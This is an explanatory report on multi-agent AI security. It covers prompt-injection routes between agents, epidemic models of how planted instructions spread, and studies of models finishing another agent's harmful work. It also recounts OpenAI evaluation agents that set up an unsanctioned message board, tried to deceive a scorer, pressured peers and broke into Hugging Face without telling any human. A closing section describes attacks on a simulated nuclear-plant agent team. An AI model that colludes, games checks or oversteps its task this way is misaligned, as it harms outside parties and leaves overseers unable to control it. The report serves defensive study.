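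Paul and Nandy tried all 14 routes on a system with six agents: an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Four of the six agents could be made to overstep their assigned roles in at least one way, even with protective instructions in their prompts. Injections through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, and the success rate over all routes was 31.2%. Four defences together cut the overall rate to 4.2%.

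| Defence | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Signing every message and recording where its content came from | Injection between agents fell by 91% |
| Cleaning text whenever it passes between agents or from a tool | Injection through tool outputs fell by 78% |
| Giving each agent only the tools its role needs | No agent gained extra privileges |
| Watching for unusual patterns of messages | Caught 84% of attempts to spread through the orchestrator |

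A signature alone wouldn't have helped in the compliance example, because the compliance agent did send the approval. The record of where the content came from would help, provided the receiving agent or other software checked it. The abstract and slides for *Beyond Single-Model Injection* omit the names of the models and the number of trials, so the percentages may be less precise than they look. It is also unclear how well the combination would work against attackers who adapt to it, since such attackers get past single defences more than 85% of the time, according to the slides.

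Attacks can also combine routes. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on multi-agent security and traces attacks from the attacker's starting point to the final damage. In one typical case, outside content enters the system, trusted agents relay it, and it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each handoff looks acceptable by itself, so the violation is visible only to someone who follows the content and the permissions all the way through.

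The review also found that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread. Shutting down the first infected agent doesn't remove what it has already copied into memories, files and other agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) similarly warns that undoing the damage is much harder once agents share memory.

### How the research developed

Two studies from 2024 introduced the idea that an attack can spread from one AI agent to another. In *Agent Smith*, researchers put a manipulated image into the memory of one agent in a simulated population, and it spread as agents interacted in pairs. *Prompt Infection* showed a similar spread using text that copied itself from agent to agent. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigné and colleagues tracked malicious instructions over several handoffs and found that defences which slowed the spread could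 also make agents worse at working together. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues describe these early results as evidence that a local failure can affect a whole network.

Later experiments confirmed that instructions can travel through several agents and showed large differences between models. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared programming project and 30 turns each. One agent, which could only send messages, started with a prompt that an automated search had refined to spread a belief. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

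Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmless beliefs spread between agents with nearly all the models they tested. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

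*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), published a month later, reports a less reassuring result. In its simulations, an attack spread through the ordinary documents that users exchanged, even though their agents could not message each other.

### A simple epidemic model

Whether an instruction spreads widely depends on its reproduction number, the average number of agents that one infected agent goes on to infect. In the simplest model,

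$$R = k \times q,$$

where $k$ is the number of agents that an infected agent contacts and $q$ is the chance that each of them adopts the instruction. As an illustration, suppose that $k$ is four. If $q$ is 0.3, then $R$ is 1.2 and the number of newly infected agents tends to grow from one round to the next. If $q$ is 0.2, then $R$ is 0.8 and the spread dies out, after reaching an average of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ agents, including the first.

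Small improvements in resistance can therefore matter a great deal when $R$ is near the threshold of 1. An outbreak can also die out by chance. If the first agent has four contacts and a 0.3 chance of infecting each, it infects nobody 24% of the time ($0.7^4$). In an unlimited population, about 60% of outbreaks that start from one agent would die out, even though $R$ is above 1.

Wu and colleagues replace $k$ with $\lambda/\gamma$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which an infected agent passes text to others and $\gamma$ is the rate at which infected agents recover or are isolated. An agent that contacts one other agent an hour and stays infected for four hours makes four contacts. With an adoption chance of 0.3, that gives an $R$ of 1.2. If operators detect and isolate the agent after two hours, it makes only two contacts and $R$ falls to 0.6, so quick detection can stop an outbreak without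 making any agent more resistant.

*AgentWorm* (2026) uses this kind of model to project how far an attack could spread. It assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and uses measured adoption rates of 84% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Each infected agent would therefore infect 4.2 others per cycle in a MiniMax population and 2.0 in a Kimi population. If operators found and cleaned 5% of the infected agents each cycle, about 95% of a Kimi population would still end up infected, because cleaned agents catch the instruction again. By the same formula, cleaning half of them each cycle would leave about 37% infected, and operators would have to clean more than two thirds to end the outbreak. These figures are projections that assume all agents are alike, not observations of a real population.

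### What happened in groups of 30

*Share-Borne AI Virus* allows a rare comparison of the model with simulated outbreaks. The researchers created 36 imaginary workplaces and social circles of 3 to 12 people, and three larger ones of 30. Each person had an AI assistant with a private memory, which acted only when its user asked it to read, write or edit a document.

The attacker planted text in one document, or in three for the larger groups of assistants. An assistant that followed the text would retain the attacker's goal and send each document it wrote to an outside server, which added a new copy of the attack to the document. All assistants in a run used the same model.

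| Model | Assistants infected in small groups | Small-group runs with at least four handoffs | Assistants infected in groups of 30 | Early $R$ | Later $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The values of $R$ come from the groups of 30. $R$ was above 1 early in each outbreak and fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained, much as in a real epidemic. But each early value is based on only 19 to 30 infections, and Kimi's early value is high largely because a single assistant infected 19 others.

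That assistant shows one weakness of the simple model, which treats all agents as equal. Across the large groups, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. In a company, the most widely read agent might be an orchestrator or an agent that writes daily reports. Wu and colleagues' full model allows a different rate for each pair of agent types, but someone would have to measure those rates in a working system.

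The simple model also leaves out memory. It assumes that an agent stops spreading the instruction once it recovers, but an infected document keeps circulating. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and those assistants and the ones they infected made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, one branch of the outbreak stalled for 23 steps and then resumed. Wiping an assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak, because the next infected document could restart it.

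A third weakness is that the instruction can change or disappear as agents copy it. The outside server largely prevented this by supplying fresh copies. In a test without the server, using a smaller DeepSeek model, infected assistants left the attack out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first handoff and about 65% at the second and third. The copies that survived were mostly intact. The adoption chance $q$ may therefore stay steady for documents that carry the attack, even as fewer documents carry it.

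Blocking connections to unknown servers is therefore a valuable defence, though it wouldn't stop every attack. The attack's goal also affects how far it spreads. When the researchers used goals that would directly harm security, such as muting alerts, the share of infected assistants in small groups fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attack also made fewer handoffs, with at least four in 8% of Luna's runs, down from 24%.

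A model's resistance mostly raised the cost of developing an attack. Finding text that worked took 109 trial runs and $1.71 in model calls for GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 runs and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped the search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time. They expect a longer search would have succeeded, as it did with Luna, but that is a guess from one example. A single warning sentence may also protect less well against an attacker who can afford thousands of attempts.

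### Continuing what another agent started

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain how agents that rarely misbehave by themselves could join in large-scale misconduct. They had in mind the OpenAI evaluation agents that, as METR (2026) describes, coordinated an attack through an unsanctioned message board. Their explanation is that one agent occasionally goes wrong by accident and others then copy it, unless they resist or correct themselves. (They call the accident a mutation, which is a different use of the word from changes in copied text.)

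To test the copying step, the researchers at Tencent's Zhuque Lab built 20 scenarios about tasks such as responding to incidents, approving software releases and handling refunds. Each model faced every scenario once in each of three forms: a legitimate task, a direct request to do something forbidden, and a record of another agent's work on the forbidden task. That record ended just before the harmful action, and the model's only new instruction was to continue. The researchers used a protected log to count the harmful actions that the tested model carried out itself.

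| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the four models were much more likely to finish harmful work than to start it on request. DeepSeek's response changed from harmless to harmful in nine of the 20 scenarios and never changed the other way. Qwen's difference was one scenario and could easily be chance. GPT-5.5's rate of harmful responses rose from 21% to 53%, though Wu and colleagues accessed it through a third-party provider and tested it in a slightly different format.

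The effect depended heavily on whether the record contained a complete, ready-to-run action. DeepSeek did no harm when it received the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the record, but did harm in 85% of scenarios when it received all of it. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm with six of the 22 shortened records that still included a complete request to use a tool, and with none of the other 38. Not all the harmless results reflect good judgement, because DeepSeek never completed the task safely with a shortened record. It either timed out or left the task unfinished.

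These tests measured only one handoff and didn't check whether the second agent would pass the plan to a third, so they can't be used to estimate a reproduction number. There were no harmful actions in 20 legitimate tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, a system that runs thousands of tasks would take harmful actions in hundreds of them.

Wu and colleagues also looked for hidden contacts in 14 setups that developers use to test agents. In one popular tool's default configuration, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a shared network. Turning off the receiving environment's network access blocked this exchange. An organisation that counts only the connections it designed may therefore underestimate $k$.

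### Chains, hierarchies and open networks

The shape of a network determines how many agents an infected agent can reach. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that nine agents each have a 0.3 chance of adopting an instruction on first contact, and that no contact repeats.

- In a chain, an instruction that starts with the first agent reaches an average of 0.43 others.
- In a hierarchy with one orchestrator and eight workers, it reaches an average of 0.93 others if it starts with a worker and 2.4 if it starts with the orchestrator.
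- In an open network, where every agent contacts all the others, it reaches an average of 2.4 in the first round and then keeps spreading.

*Mind Viruses* offers some support for this. When the first infected agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, few agents adopted the belief. But the researchers had developed their messages in open networks, so messages designed for a two-step route might have persuaded more agents.

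*Share-Borne AI Virus* found almost no correlation between the share of infected assistants and features such as group size or the number of connections. All its small groups had connected, randomly generated networks, so this result doesn't compare chains with hierarchies. Which documents happened to carry the attack and who read them mattered more in these groups, which suggests that counting connections isn't enough to predict how far an attack spreads.

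To tell whether the group itself causes harm, researchers need to know what a single agent would do with the same input, as well as how different network shapes compare. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security. For 21 of them, a comparison with a single agent would have shown whether the group made an existing weakness worse, but only six made that comparison. Many of the 44 works also leave out basic details. The network's shape is described in 38, the models are named in 32, and the exact number of agents is given in only 18.

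In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked both a single agent and multi-agent systems, all running GPT-4o, to carry out harmful web-browser, programming and desktop tasks. Each multi-agent system had four specialist agents, arranged in a chain, an open mesh or a star around an orchestrator.

| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks completed | Harmful programming tasks completed | Harmful desktop tasks completed |
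|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The mesh was the safest arrangement for browser tasks, but the star was the safest multi-agent arrangement for the other two types of task. This is probably because of how much of the task each agent could see. In the browser tests, every agent in the mesh could see the whole goal and refuse it, while the star's orchestrator gave each specialist a small, harmless-looking step. In the programming tests, the chain ran from design to code, review and testing, so a harmful request could look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

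This experiment involves a malicious user, not an infected agent, so it measures how well groups recognise harm rather than how fast an instruction spreads. An open network may help agents recognise harm by giving more of them enough context to notice that something is wrong, but it also gives an infected agent more contacts to spread the instruction to.

How the agents are arranged matters less with newer models, at least for this threat. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful programming tasks and at most 3% of the browser ones, however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles. With GPT-4o, letting agents see more of each other's work through shared memory made only one of the six tested combinations of task and arrangement consistently safer.

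### The cost of making agents suspicious

An agent that rejects everything other agents send can't pick up a malicious instruction from them, but it can't cooperate with them either. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the 2025 paper's term "multi-agent security tax" for the loss of efficiency and performance that comes with stronger controls on how agents work together.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured one such drawback in its tests of ways to protect agents' memory. A separate model checked memory files for signs of prompt injection, and it flagged all 104 infected files and none of the 104 ordinary ones. But when the researchers added legitimate instructions to ordinary files, such as a user's request to confirm totals before ordering, the checker flagged all 24, because it was detecting instructions in general rather than attacks.

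The researchers then asked the checker whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. It still caught every memory infected with the main attack text, and false alarms fell from 24 to four. With so few examples, the actual rate of false alarms on legitimate instructions could be from about 5% to 37%. The four remaining false alarms involved rules about handling data, such as archiving chat logs every week. A SOC has many rules like that, so its false-alarm rate could be higher than an office assistant's.

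More seriously, the checker missed four cases out of five when the researchers removed the instructions and left only a false belief. Such a belief won't copy itself, but it can still mislead the agent that holds it. The cover stories that fooled triage models in the log experiments worked in much the same way.

Agents can sometimes resist malicious instructions and still cooperate well on legitimate tasks. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than the star, but it also completed only 81% of legitimate tasks, compared with the star's 98%. When the mesh's agents shared their full working history, they completed 98% of legitimate tasks and only 8% of harmful ones. However, the improvement was only seven of 42 legitimate tasks, and sharing the history made the mesh less safe in the desktop tests.

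Suspicion also costs people's time. Tsegai and colleagues' cautious triage system, for example, sent almost a fifth of all alerts to human analysts.

### From artificial groups to a SOC

In the four-agent pipeline from the water utility example, each agent passes its work to one other agent. The reproduction number therefore can't exceed 1, and a false claim can't spread like an epidemic within a single case. The attack can still succeed, because the attacker needs only the response agent to act. If each handoff has an independent chance $q$ of preserving a false claim, the claim survives all three handoffs with probability $q^3$. That is 2.7% if $q$ is 0.3, and 73% if $q$ is 0.9.

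Even a 2.7% success rate may be too high for a system that handles thousands of alerts. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and failures may alert the defenders. The handoffs aren't independent either, particularly if all four agents run the same model and tend to accept the same false claims.

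Shared memory could carry errors from later agents in the pipeline back to earlier ones. Suppose an investigation agent wrongly records that a hostile address belongs to an authorised security scanner. If the triage agent consults that record for later alerts, one mistake can affect hundreds of cases without any agent copying an instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covered 116 papers and found no benchmark testing attacks that build up over several sessions. The survey ended in April 2026, before the document experiments.

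Wu and colleagues' handoff test is probably the most relevant of these experiments to a SOC. Models were most likely to cause harm when they received a complete action with a record of apparently careful work behind it, which is what a response agent often gets. Wu and colleagues recommend checking any such action afresh against the current user's authority, the policy and the intended target. In a SOC, ordinary software could do part of this, for example by refusing to isolate any computer on a list of plant systems.

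Other results transfer less well to SOC agents. Personal assistants write free-form documents for many readers, and a self-copying instruction can go unnoticed in them. A triage agent that can output only a verdict and a case number has little means of passing one on, but most SOC agents probably also write summaries, which can carry a false claim. Yang and colleagues criticise 42 of the 44 evaluations for using groups whose members never change. This limitation matters less for SOCs because many of their pipelines also have fixed membership, except where an orchestrator creates new agents as it works.

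A test for SOCs could borrow its design from the chain arrangement in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), where hostile content enters through the first of seven agents and only the last can act. An attack counts as successful only if it produces the intended effect at the end of the chain. A SOC could plant false claims in test alerts and count how often its response agent acts on them. It could then give the same alerts to a single agent to see whether dividing the work makes acting on false claims more or less frequent.

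## The OpenAI evaluation agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the experiments on spreading instructions, researchers supplied the harmful text, but in July 2026 AI agents began working together on a harmful project without an attacker to start it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

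Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises, where they studied the agents' messages and recorded reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account, and a longer technical report accompanies it.

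OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack's main period, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. The 90% figure covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly.

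The agents did limited damage to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 production servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own models were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

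### Impossible tasks and a message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

Some of the tasks can't be solved that way, though the benchmark's developers didn't intend this. They estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw is no use for solving the task. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

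Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some examined a shared service that supplied software to all the agents, where they noticed traces of other agents. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where others might see it. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

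Agents in training runs had been leaving notes for one another in the same service since May. OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt the service at the start of July, but agents kept leaving notes. OpenAI trains some of its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels. The training then sometimes rewarded them for using these channels.

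### A false belief about the scoring

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they would have received full marks for submitting it, but they didn't know that. They had read the public paper and code for ExploitGym, which describe a second check on how an agent obtained its flag, and concluded that a scorer would read their records and disqualify them for using the shortcut. They called an agent that had already seen the answer to its task "poisoned".

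The inference was reasonable, and wrong only about the version OpenAI was running. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a discussion of the investigators' report on the forum LessWrong, one reader said the agents had "confabulated" the check, but withdrew the word after another reader pointed to the public code.

Agents stated the belief on the board as fact. They warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks, and PHASEONE10841 passed the belief on to another agent in its notes. Any agent that accepted it had a reason to look for ways to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think that projects with this aim made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

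None of the 1,200 agents corrected the mistake, probably because an agent could test it only by submitting an answer, which ended the agent's run. An agent that passed by using the shortcut couldn't report afterwards that it had worked.

The agents on the board were better at correcting errors that they could check. Their virtual computers sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. The theory lost support after other agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. When one agent wrongly predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, others soon rejected its reasoning. A later prediction still persuaded some agents to hurry their experiments, though it was also wrong. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a group of agents can correct a false belief when they see evidence against it.

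Agreement among the agents was also weak evidence that the belief was true, because about 95% of those involved ran the same internal research model and had read the same documents. Unlike the copied instructions in the epidemic model, agents could pick up this belief directly from the public paper, so isolating the first agent to hold it wouldn't have stopped it from spreading.

### How one agent came to assign the work

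About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived and asked for its notes. PHASEONE10841 handed over its research because the second agent had a much larger compute budget left. The second agent saw that many agents were duplicating each other's work and started assigning jobs.

The successor sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate were about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. They put its share at roughly 20% at first, falling to 5% by 11 July as other coordinators emerged. Agents that accepted a job often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the successor.

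This agent took on the role of orchestrator, which OpenAI had not assigned to it, because it could run for longer than most and other agents did what it asked. One researcher noted that the models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they treated a message from an unfamiliar agent as an instruction. The investigators weren't allowed to pursue that question.

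The agents also developed rules for working together. They could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. This sometimes worked well. One agent announced a countdown before taking over from an absent teammate, as others had done earlier, and the teammate thanked it. Another gave the other agents on the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead.

Names on the board were easy to fake, and on 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders.

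Without that distinction, an agent can mistake another agent's message for authorisation, as happened in a case OpenAI describes. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that the user had asked it to attack only the test program. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent carried on, although nobody entitled to approve the action had done so.

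### Taking risks for the group

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. The agents were trying to find out, for example, what the scorer did after a submission, when the submitting agent would no longer be there to observe it. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer.

Recruiters could apply a lot of pressure. One agent had agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned, so it had no score to lose, and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent decided to keep its promise, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did. A different agent agreed to end its run early despite having a very large budget left, reasoning that its prospects were probably close to zero anyway.

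The false belief about scoring made these sacrifices seem small. If an agent runs an experiment that ends its run with a fail, it gives up whatever chance $p$ it had of passing its task. A poisoned agent believed that $p$ was near 0, so almost any benefit to the others seemed to justify the experiment. But an agent that held the correct flag could have submitted it and passed, so its true $p$ was close to 1.

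That doesn't explain all the cooperation. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, explicit trades were rare, and the investigators noticed no agents that used others' work without contributing. Agents often mentioned helping their "peers" or "the collective" in their recorded reasoning. But the agent that first proposed gathering information about the scorer prepared to do it, then withdrew minutes before submitting because it decided that the risk to its own score was too high.

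### Why most agents joined the attack

Agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to understand the scorer, hoping that the company's systems held records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July one agent obtained login credentials and shared them on the board, and early the next day it reported that it could read private files. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

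Wijk and colleagues had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and identify why each one joined. The model could assign more than one reason to an agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access or credentials the group could share | 66 |
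| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%, but the investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge, because a record of someone else's run might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring.

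Only a quarter of these agents seem to have joined because another agent told them to. Removing the coordinators might have made the attack slower and less organised, but it probably wouldn't have stopped most agents from joining.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent working alone could also have used the impossible task as an excuse, but this one could cite its peers only because the agents could see each other.

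Ethical objections affected particular tactics more than the attack as a whole. One agent proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the group.

### The agents that refused

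Wijk and colleagues found one agent that declined to take part. It concluded that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face in search of hidden records, and judged this to be malicious activity. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither report gives the total number of agents that refused. Fewer than 54 of the 533 agents failed to join quickly, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

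None of the agents told a human. A search of about 1,300 agents' records found between three and six that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach a person, though they didn't look for a way. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

The refusals therefore did little to slow the attack. It lost most of its force at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

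### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits and answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all their data came from 7 July onwards. They couldn't examine the earlier message boards, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say they marked every redaction that affected something important to their conclusions.

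The counts look reliable. After the second visit, the investigators had records for about 285 agents, which covered only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, with records for about 1,300 agents. To test it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and matched 99 to an agent in the set.

The account of the agents' motives is less certain. There was far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but couldn't rule out that it had. Some agents had also altered small parts of their own activity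 records, apparently while testing ways to fool the scorer.

Several LessWrong commenters thought these terms were unacceptable. One argued that the report wasn't independent in any normal sense, because METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back, and wanted outside investigators to have powers closer to those of American transport accident investigators. Another objected to using a participant in the incident to analyse it, an approach that would fail badly if the models were colluding. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data fell short, and that a limited outside report was much better than none.

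The investigation was incomplete by METR's own standard. Before it began, METR had said that outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, search the training data and trace the causes of the behaviour, according to The Decoder. The authors also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI for an explanation of why the models behaved this way.

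OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself from the start. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the company admitted its role. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The technical report partly met his request for transparency.

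### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and blames four tendencies in its models: cheating to raise their scores, continuing with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting each other's goals. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

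People had also missed warnings. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the failure didn't know how significant the message board was.

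The test also ran without most of the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The company has since found that its production software and standing instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It says its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

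Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested them after the incident, when it had already used what it learned to improve the monitor. The monitor may do less well on new kinds of behaviour. The June alert also shows that detection does not stop agents if staff let them continue. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

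### What carries over to defensive agents

The 90% figure isn't a reliable forecast for a security operations centre's (SOC's) own agents, because OpenAI had told the evaluation agents to hack, given them many tasks they couldn't complete and let some run for days. Agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. The main model was experimental and trained for persistence and teamwork, but the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with its usual cybersecurity filters switched off.

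Tasks with no good answer are common in a SOC too, such as deciding whether an alert is harmless when the relevant logs are missing. If the system accepts only "harmless" or "malicious", the agent has to guess or find some other way to finish. Allowing it to answer "can't tell", and sending those cases to a person, would give it the safe way to stop that the ExploitGym agents lacked. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

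Long-lived false beliefs are probably an even closer match. The ExploitGym agents' false belief about the scorer was never corrected because they received no results. A SOC's agents rarely get feedback when they close an alert by mistake, so an error in their shared memory could last for months. Human review of a random sample of closed alerts would provide that feedback, but someone would also have to correct the memory.

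The "GO" message resembles the order that a response agent receives from a decision agent, so it is another reason to have ordinary software check such orders. Agents should also have a simple way to alert a person. A list of the channels between agents should include ticket systems and software stores, which people don't usually think of as communication tools.

Watching each agent separately may not be enough. One participant in the LessWrong discussion worried that coordination might not be obvious in any single agent's record, and that overseers would increasingly rely on summaries by models that sympathise with the agents being monitored. Wijk and colleagues needed about $400,000 worth of model use, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse less than a week of activity. Few utilities could pay for that. But a pipeline of four agents produces far less text, and an analyst could read every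 message between them for a sample of cases each week.

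## AI operator teams in simulated control rooms and power grids

Researchers have also tested AI agents as operators of power plants and grids, so far in simulations. In a real plant or grid, a bad decision could damage equipment or hurt people. An attacker may persuade the agents to take an unsafe action, or feed false measurements to both the agents and the software that checks them.

### Talking a control room into an accident

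*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) puts a team of five AI agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. A senior reactor operator has the final say. A reactor operator and a turbine operator each run one side of the plant, a field operator does minor jobs, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. The same language model plays all five roles in any one run.

The simulator tracks six safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, carrying that heat away, keeping the cooling circuit intact, keeping the containment building sealed and preventing a release of radioactivity. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them. The simulator determines this from the plant's state, so nobody has to judge whether an agent's words were harmful.

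The attacker can reach the team through four channels:

- messages from outside, such as notices from a regulator
- messages from someone posing as a manager or maintenance worker
- suppliers' advisories and draft procedures
- the output of a compromised AI agent that the operators may consult

The attacker is an AI agent that can send up to ten messages in a session. After each message, it receives a short summary of the effect and can change its approach. Ordinary software classifies the risk of every action the team proposes and always refuses some, such as disabling a safety system. A simple program stands in for the human who must approve other high-risk actions.

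In one experiment, the attacker wrote new messages in 574 sessions against each of two models. In another, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models.

| Model playing the whole team | Safety function lost, new attacks | Safety function lost, recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
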